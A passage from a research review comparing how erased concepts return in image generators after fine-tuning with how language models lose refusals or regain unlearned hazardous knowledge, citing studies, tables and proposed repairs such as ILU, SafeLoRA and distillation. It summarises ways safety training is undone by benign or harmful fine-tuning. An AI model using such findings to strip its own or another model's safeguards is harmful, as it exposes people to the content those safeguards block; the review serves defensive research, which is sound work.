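To see why, let $\theta^*$ be the original weights, $\theta_{\text{er}}$ the erased ones, and $\delta = \theta_{\text{er}} - \theta^*$ the change that the erasure made. Let $f(\theta)$ be the model's noise predictions for some set of harmless prompts. Suppose that someone trains the erased model to match the original's predictions on those prompts, by minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(\theta) - f(\theta^*)\|^2$. If the erasure was a small change, the two sets of predictions differ by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how each prediction responds to each weight. A gradient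 step with step size $\tau$ is then

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\tau J^{\top}J\delta$$

The direction back to the original weights is $-\delta$, and the inner product of the step with that direction is

$$(-\delta)\cdot\Delta\theta \approx \tau\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

To this approximation, the step never points away from the original weights, whatever the prompts are about. Training on the original model's pictures is similar but less direct, since the model learns from finished images instead of the original's predictions. Guidance distorts those images somewhat, and Adam's rescaling can change the direction of the step. The training should still pull the weights toward the original ones, which would make an erasure look more fragile than it would be after fine-tuning on a user's own photographs.

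Suriyakumar and colleagues say they generated their fine-tuning pictures of celebrities and objects, but they don't name the generator. If it was Stable Diffusion 1.4, the pull toward the original weights might partly explain why fine-tuning on pictures of trout and roses brought back the model's ability to draw cars.

The same question arises for DiffusionDB, whose pictures people made with Stable Diffusion. That origin, as well as suggestive content, could help explain why they did more damage than the DreamBench++ pictures in Li and colleagues' tests. The two sets also differed in how often each picture was repeated. Both runs lasted 200 steps, so the model trained on each of the 100 DiffusionDB pictures about twice and each of the 200 DreamBench++ pictures about once.

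The origin of the pictures can't fully explain resurgence, because erased concepts also return when the pictures come from elsewhere. In both *The Illusion of Unlearning* and the study by Aladawi and colleagues, the pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3, which has its own weights, and the golf ball still returned after erasure with ESD. The pictures in DreamBench++ came from real-world platforms, and training on them still weakened all five existing erasure methods.

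The source of the training data may still affect how strongly an erased concept resurges. In Siddiqui and colleagues' work, image classifiers recovered less after training on unfamiliar images. It would be easy to test this directly in image generators by using the same harmless prompts to make two sets of pictures, one with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and one with another model, and fine-tuning a separate copy of the same erased model on each set.

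### The wording of the captions

Captions may matter as much as pictures. In the experiments by Suriyakumar and colleagues, many training captions had the same wording as the test prompts, with only the name changed. For objects, all the captions had the form "a photo of the [object]", and the test prompts had the form "a photo of the [erased object]". For Iron Man, the five caption templates were identical to the five test prompts. This training teaches the model to respond strongly to the shared words, which could help bring back an erased concept when its name appears among them. A user's captions would rarely match the test prompts so closely.

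Shared wording isn't enough to bring a concept back. Iron Man barely returned after being erased with ESD, and objects erased with MACE didn't return at all. A concept can also return without shared wording, as the golf ball did in *The Illusion of Unlearning* after training on varied captions written by GPT-4o. Nobody has measured how much shared wording adds to resurgence.

The translated captions in the SPQR benchmark show more clearly that text makes a difference. Alam and colleagues fine-tuned every erased model on about 5,000 examples of each kind of data, with the full fine-tuning recipe. Averaging the robustness scores of all eleven methods gives this order, from most damage to least:

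| Fine-tuning data | Average robustness score |
|---|---|
| COCO with Hindi captions | 0.37 |
| COCO with Arabic captions | 0.39 |
| COCO with Spanish captions | 0.51 |
| COCO with French captions | 0.54 |
| COCO with English captions | 0.60 |
| Cartoons, paintings and other art | 0.65 |
| Medical images | 0.77 |

The translated sets contain the same kind of everyday photographs as the English one, so the extra damage probably comes from the captions. Hindi captions did more harm than English ones to all eleven methods. A likely reason is that the text encoder, CLIP, was trained mostly on English. It can capture some of the meaning of French and Spanish captions, which share an alphabet and many words with English, but much less of Hindi or Arabic ones. The model then has to learn almost from scratch how Hindi and Arabic captions relate to the pictures, and this may force larger changes to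 the layers that connect text to images. Alam and colleagues didn't measure how far the weights moved, which would test this explanation.

MACE scored 0.979 after training on Arabic captions but 0.606 after Hindi ones, although both languages should be about equally unfamiliar to CLIP. The team fine-tuned with a single random seed, so it is impossible to tell how much of this gap is due to chance.

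### How related the pictures have to be

Medical images did the least damage on average, and ten of the eleven methods scored higher after training on them than after training on COCO. The medical set is largely chest X-rays and brain scans, which look nothing like the violent and sexual images in the test, whereas COCO has many photos of people in ordinary scenes. Because the erasures, the training recipe and the number of examples stayed the same, this comparison is the clearest sign that less related data is safer.

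Alam and colleagues' results don't support their broader claim that all methods hold up better on specialised data than on general data. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX, both methods they tested scored higher after fine-tuning on COCO than after fine-tuning on the mixture of art and medical images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, UCE, RECE, ESD and SPM did too. Art seems to account for this, since all four scored lower after art than after COCO.

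Resurgence is less likely when the fine-tuning images are less related to the erased concept, but it can still happen. In tests by Gao and colleagues, even fine-tuning on pictures of pets, desks and trees brought back some nudity after ESD-U had erased it.

It also isn't obvious how to measure relatedness. *The Illusion of Unlearning* orders its ten concepts by comparing text embeddings of their names. By this measure, a golf ball is closer to a golf tee, which has a similar use but a completely different shape, than to a soccer ball. Aladawi and colleagues argue that a U-Net organises concepts by shape, texture and colour, so visual similarity should matter more than meaning. Their evidence is indirect, because it comes from their defence, which worked better with pearls and eggs as retain concepts than with other sports balls. The UCE results in *The Illusion of Unlearning* fit this idea,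 because the golf ball didn't return during the four rounds of golf scenes, but its rate rose from 1% to 10% during the rounds with tennis balls, baseball gloves and soccer balls. However, that rise is about nine images, and the later rounds also came after more training.

If resurgence depends mainly on visual similarity, fine-tuning on swimwear or classical sculpture is more likely to bring back nudity than fine-tuning on pictures that only share its topic. No experiment has yet compared two training sets that differ only in how much they look like the erased concept.

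### When some of the pictures are not harmless

Large image collections are rarely clean, so a user may fine-tune on a few explicit pictures without knowing it. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this by replacing between 0% and 100% of their harmless training sets with sexually explicit images. The rate of flagged images rose with the proportion of explicit training images for every method. Once a fifth of the training images were explicit, most existing methods had rates close to that of the original, unerased model. ResAlign's rate stayed well below the others.

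If a fifth of the pictures in a set of 200 were explicit, someone would probably notice those 40 images. In a scraped collection of 50,000, a much smaller proportion could still mean hundreds of explicit images. A developer who finds that nudity has returned therefore needs to search the training data before concluding that harmless pictures caused its return.

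## Loss of safety in language models after harmless fine-tuning

Researchers found a similar effect in language models a year before the first resurgence study on image generators. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with malware. In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions weakens these refusals.

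They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through each dataset. Alpaca is a collection of instructions with answers from an earlier OpenAI model, Dolly is a similar collection from Databricks, and LLaVA-Instruct also includes pictures. Before and after training, each model answered 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst score.

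| Model | Fine-tuned on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Harmless data did much less damage than harmful data. Five passes through just ten openly harmful examples took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%.

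For Llama, the team used Meta's recommended settings, a learning rate of 0.00002 with 128 examples per step. When they raised the learning rate to 0.00005 and used 16 to 64 examples per step, the model generally became more harmful. More passes through the data did not always make it more harmful, probably because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

### How much of the damage comes from the settings

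Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training choices cause much of this loss. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches that contribute to each weight update. They counted an answer as unsafe if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, with its score for following ordinary instructions (from 1 to 10) in brackets.

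| Fine-tuned on | Standard settings | Best settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15.96 (4.46) | 4.62 (4.89) | 2.70 (4.33) |
| Alpaca | 18.46 (4.98) | 8.08 (4.67) | 3.08 (5.38) |

To test whether a low learning rate was safer only because the model learned less, Kim and colleagues trained those runs for more passes through the data. Safety still improved at similar levels of usefulness. On Dolly, the best settings made the model both safer and more useful.

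The improvement was much smaller on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised to get past refusals, where the best settings lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 57.5% to 48.9%. The score on harmless requests from the same collection also fell, from 80.5 to 74.8, so the model may have become more reluctant to answer in general.

The weight-averaging method keeps a running average of the weights during training:

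$$\bar{\theta}_t = \eta\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Kim and colleagues attribute its success to the original weights that remain in the average. But at their preferred setting, $\eta = 0.25$, the original weights make up only about a millionth of the average after ten steps. The formula as printed therefore gives almost the same model as plain fine-tuning, so the procedure that produced these results probably mixes in more of the original weights. In a separate test, a model that was half original and half fine-tuned gave unsafe answers less than 3% of the time.

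The team also added random noise to a model's weights. With a standard deviation of 0.004 per weight, the model's refusals disappeared while its usefulness declined slowly. In a model with 7 billion weights, that much noise moves the weights a total distance of about 330, while the fine-tuned models in the team's plot lie within roughly 6 of the original. If the plot uses ordinary Euclidean distance, fine-tuning damages safety with about a fiftieth of the movement, so the direction of the change must matter as well as its size.

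Others see some loss as unavoidable. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how much safety a model can keep while it gains a new ability. Both positions can be true, since fine-tuning with common settings may remove far more safety than these limits require.

### Which harmless data does the most damage

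Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety much more than others. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) sorted the Alpaca dataset into 20 clusters by how Llama-2-7B-Chat represents each example internally. Fine-tuning on 100 examples from a cluster of requests for lists raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 56%. The 100 examples most similar to openly harmful data raised it to only 41%. The paper attributes the difference to overfitting on training examples that are very alike.

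In *Benign Samples Matter!*, a 2025 study of fine-tuning on selected, unusual harmless examples, the model's harmfulness rose to a plateau once the learning rate exceeded 0.00005. Harmfulness peaked at about 50 to 100 examples and then fell as the set grew, possibly because the additional examples had less to do with harmful content.

The guardrail study also tested whether it matters how similar the new data is to the data used to train the model to refuse. The researchers trained chatbots from Llama 2 base models, using 5,000 safety examples that were either similar to the later task, dissimilar to it or randomly chosen. They then fine-tuned the chatbots on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of conversations with summaries. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after this fine-tuning. The last column is for chatbots trained on all 7,774 safety examples.

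| Model and later task | Similar | Random | Dissimilar | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| 7B, SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
| 13B, SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

Similar safety data gave weaker protection than dissimilar data in every row. The largest gap, 10.3 percentage points, overstates the effect of later training because the 13B chatbots trained on similar safety data were already about 6 points more harmful, averaged over four tasks, before that training. Using all the safety data gave stronger protection than using only a dissimilar subset.

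In contrast to the guardrail study, Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, led to no unsafe answers, even though ORCA was more similar to a public safety dataset than Dolly or Alpaca was. They warn that the similarity was tiny for all three (0.013 for ORCA, on a scale from 0 to 1) and unlikely to explain the difference in safety. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Kim and colleagues varied the later fine-tuning data for one chatbot, whereas the guardrail study varied the safety data.

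### Adding safety examples to the user's data

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can mix safety examples into the customers' data. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 500 safety examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

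Few developers publish their original safety data, so *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) has the model generate a replacement. The model writes safety-related requests and answers them, and filters remove repetitive or irrelevant ones. A second model flags unsafe answers, which the method then revises. The resulting examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

The team fine-tuned four chatbots on each of five harmless tasks, including school mathematics and medical questions. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers. Aegis and BeaverTails are publicly available AI safety datasets.

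| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

GR-SAP helped every model, but mostly by teaching new behavior rather than preserving earlier training. For Llama 3, the filtered examples with their original answers gave a rate of 5.99%, hardly better than no safety data. Removing the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 4.99%, while revising them lowered it to 0.58%, so most of the gain came from teaching the model to refuse requests it used to answer.

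The quality of the answers may also explain why BeaverTails made three of the models much worse. The guardrail study also used BeaverTails requests but paired them with answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and this cut harmful answers from 63% to 3% before any further fine-tuning.

Adding more safety data can make a model less safe. For Llama 3 trained on school mathematics, raising the share of GR-SAP data from 10% to 30% increased the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 0.9% to 8.1%. The method can also weaken some abilities. Mistral's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, was 82% without the safety data and 73% with it.

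Other repairs restrict the weight changes. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes SafeLoRA, which compares a chatbot's weights with those of its base model to find directions associated with safety. After fine-tuning, SafeLoRA projects the LoRA update back onto those directions if it departs too far from them. *Beyond Average Safety* (September 2026) argues that developers should limit how often safety gets worse, because a good average can hide individual failures.

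### Refusal and knowledge

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the information needed to do so. Refusal training mainly changes whether the model uses that information, and harmless fine-tuning can make it answer such requests again, even when the fine-tuning data contains nothing about weapons.

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a language model, so that the model fails even a multiple-choice test on the subject. Concept erasure is also meant to leave a model unable to produce something, so the return of unlearned knowledge is a closer parallel to concept resurgence than the loss of refusals is. But unlearning and refusal training differ partly in what they are meant to do. If erasure only hides a concept, an erased image generator may be much like a chatbot that refuses to answer.

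### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, used two existing methods to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chatbot. RMU pushes the model's internal representations of hazardous text toward random vectors, and NPO uses that text as a bad example and trains the model not to produce it. The team then fine-tuned the models on six unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics and judging the tone of film reviews, and tested them on multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

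Their own method, ILU (invariant LLM unlearning), adds a penalty to an existing unlearning loss $\ell_u$:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_u(\theta) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell(w\circ\theta;\,\mathcal{D})\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a harmless fine-tuning dataset, $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on it, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies the model's output. When the derivative is zero, slightly rescaling the output would not improve the fit to $\mathcal{D}$. Wang and colleagues intend the penalty to keep the model stable during later training, but it restricts only one direction of change in a model with billions of weights, so it can't guarantee stability.

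The table shows accuracy on the WMDP questions, where the original model scored 64%. Accuracy after fine-tuning is averaged over the six tasks and three points during each run. The last column gives the share lost, measured as it was for image generators.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 81% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% | 9% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 31% |
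| NPO with ILU | 44% | 44% | 0% |

Fine-tuning can restore a model's memory of unlearned text almost completely. Unlearning a set of BBC news articles with NPO cut the score for word-for-word recall from 58.40 to 2.53, and fine-tuning on WinoGrande then raised it to 57.27. With ILU instead of NPO, the score stayed at 0 after fine-tuning.

The ILU models in the table used only the mathematics data for the penalty, but their unlearning also lasted through fine-tuning on the other five tasks. Using three datasets gave no more protection, whereas ResAlign, the image repair that simulates fine-tuning, gained most of its protection from varied data. ILU protected less well when Wang and colleagues deliberately retrained the models on 60 hazardous examples. Accuracy after RMU rose from 32% to 64% without ILU and to 46% with it.

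They also measured the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights, which nobody has done for resurgence in Stable Diffusion. The cosine between the fine-tuning change and the direction back to the original weights was 0.41 after NPO and −0.09 with ILU. The typical value for random directions in a model of this size would be about 0.00001, so fine-tuning after NPO clearly moved the weights partly back toward their original values.

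The movement back may be an ordinary effect of fine-tuning, so it does not show that the missing knowledge played a special role. When the team fine-tuned the original model, which had nothing to recover, its weights changed in almost exactly the opposite direction to NPO's unlearning change, with a cosine of −0.92. This is surprising, because Wang and colleagues describe the mathematics data and WMDP as having nearly unrelated directions in weight space.

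### Forgetting that reverses and forgetting that lasts

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026, first released in 2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues mostly retrained models on the same data the models had unlearned. Recovery after such retraining is weak evidence about whether unlearned knowledge returns by accident. But one of their tests is more informative because it also measured abilities that the retraining did not cover.

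The team had Yi-6B, an open language model, unlearn 100 batches of scientific abstracts and computer code by gradient ascent. This damaged nearly everything the model could do. They then retrained it on the unlearned abstracts and code, with these results:

| Accuracy (%) | Original | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned text | 78.9 | 9.1 | 80.0 |
| Text it was meant to keep | 65.5 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
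| School mathematics | 39.6 | 0.0 | 39.9 |
| Common-sense questions | 73.1 | 19.6 | 70.2 |

Brief training on abstracts and code could hardly have taught the model school mathematics from nothing, so the ability must have survived even though the model had scored zero. This resembles how the image generator could produce cars again after training on pictures of trout.

When the researchers unlearned with a learning rate six times as high, the damage was permanent. Accuracy on the unlearned text fell to 0% and recovered to only 2% after retraining, and the other abilities did not recover either. Before retraining, a measure of how far the model's internal activations had shifted was already 133, compared with about 12 after the reversible unlearning.

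A more selective method, which changes only influential weights, came closer to lasting removal while keeping the model usable. It cut accuracy on the unlearned text from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it to only 31.5%. Unlearning also lowered accuracy by 14 points on the text that the model was meant to keep.

### Training a new model on the old one's outputs

Unlearning lasts longer if the developer trains a new model to imitate the unlearned one, according to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). The new model starts from random weights, so it does not inherit traces of the removed knowledge hidden in the old weights. It learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, which no longer show that knowledge.

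The researchers tested this with three unlearning methods, including RMU, on a language task and an arithmetic task. The training text was half Korean and half English for the language task, and 75% arithmetic and 25% English for the arithmetic task. They compared how quickly the unlearned model, the student and a model trained on filtered data relearned the missing ability. The experiments on Stable Diffusion did not include a control like the filtered model.

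Kodama and colleagues found the same advantage in their tiny logic networks, where an erased clause never came back after this kind of training. The drawback is that in the language and arithmetic experiments, the student needed as many training steps as the original model. Doing the same for Stable Diffusion would mean repeating most of its original training, which is what developers use erasure to avoid.

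### How far the likeness to image generators goes

Higher learning rates generally do more damage in both language models and image generators, but only the language experiments show that a lower rate can preserve safety when the model learns the new task equally well. Kim and colleagues found that after training on Dolly, unsafe answers made up 16.0% of a language model's answers with full fine-tuning but 3.7% with LoRA. In the SPQR benchmark for image generators, however, LoRA did more harm than full fine-tuning to several erasures, including UCE's.

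The comparison with image generators is much looser for data similarity. Image studies compare new pictures with the erased concept, while the guardrail study compares new text with the safety examples. Those examples contain both harmful requests and refusals, so similarity to them could mean similarity to either. The form of the data may be a closer parallel. Fine-tuning on lists did unusual damage to chatbots' safety, and Xu and colleagues cite evidence that unlearned knowledge returns more readily when new text shares its sentence structure than when it shares its topic. Captions worded like the test prompts may have a similar effect in image generators.

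There is better evidence that the changes are shallow in both cases. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* found that three kinds of safety training, including unlearning, change a language model's weights very little. Safety behaviour can also be hidden. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning shifts it to less influential parts of the model without erasing it.

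The weights of chatbots may not move in the same way as those of image generators. The gradient view predicts that fine-tuning moves an image generator's weights back toward the original model. For chatbots, *AsFT* reports that moving the weights along the line between the unaligned and aligned models preserves safety, while moving them at right angles to it quickly damages safety. The first finding can hold only within limits, since moving all the way back along the line would give the unaligned model. Even so, the results suggest that a chatbot can lose its refusals without returning to its earlier weights.

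The linear argument of Suriyakumar and colleagues cannot explain both cases either, because it depends on the noise that diffusion training adds to every image, and ordinary language-model training adds none. Unlearned knowledge still returns in language models, so noise prediction cannot be a general requirement for it to return.

Repairs for language models are similar in design to those for image generators. TAR, for example, simulates later training on a language model, as ResAlign does on an image generator. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, TAR protected unlearning about as well as ILU but took 7,442 minutes, compared with 118 for ILU. ILU would therefore be worth trying on image generators, although its penalty would have to be adapted to noise prediction.

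A company could also mix protective examples into each customer's training data for an image generator. For instance, it could add pairs such as "Van Gogh style" with an abstract painting, which DiMUM uses during erasure. All four image repairs act before the customer's training, whereas SafeLoRA corrects the weight update afterwards. Using SafeLoRA for erasure would require both the original and the erased weights. A company could keep the original weights private on its own servers, but if it published them so that others could protect their models, anyone could use the unerased model.

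Nobody has run the same protocol on language models and image generators. The language studies mostly use open models with up to 14 billion weights, test refusals or factual answers, and often train for thousands of steps. The image studies use different amounts of training and detect faces, objects or nudity. A common protocol would erase comparable knowledge from both, such as facts about a person from a language model and the same person's face from an image generator. It would then train both on unrelated data until they had learned their new tasks equally well, and include models never trained on data about the person.
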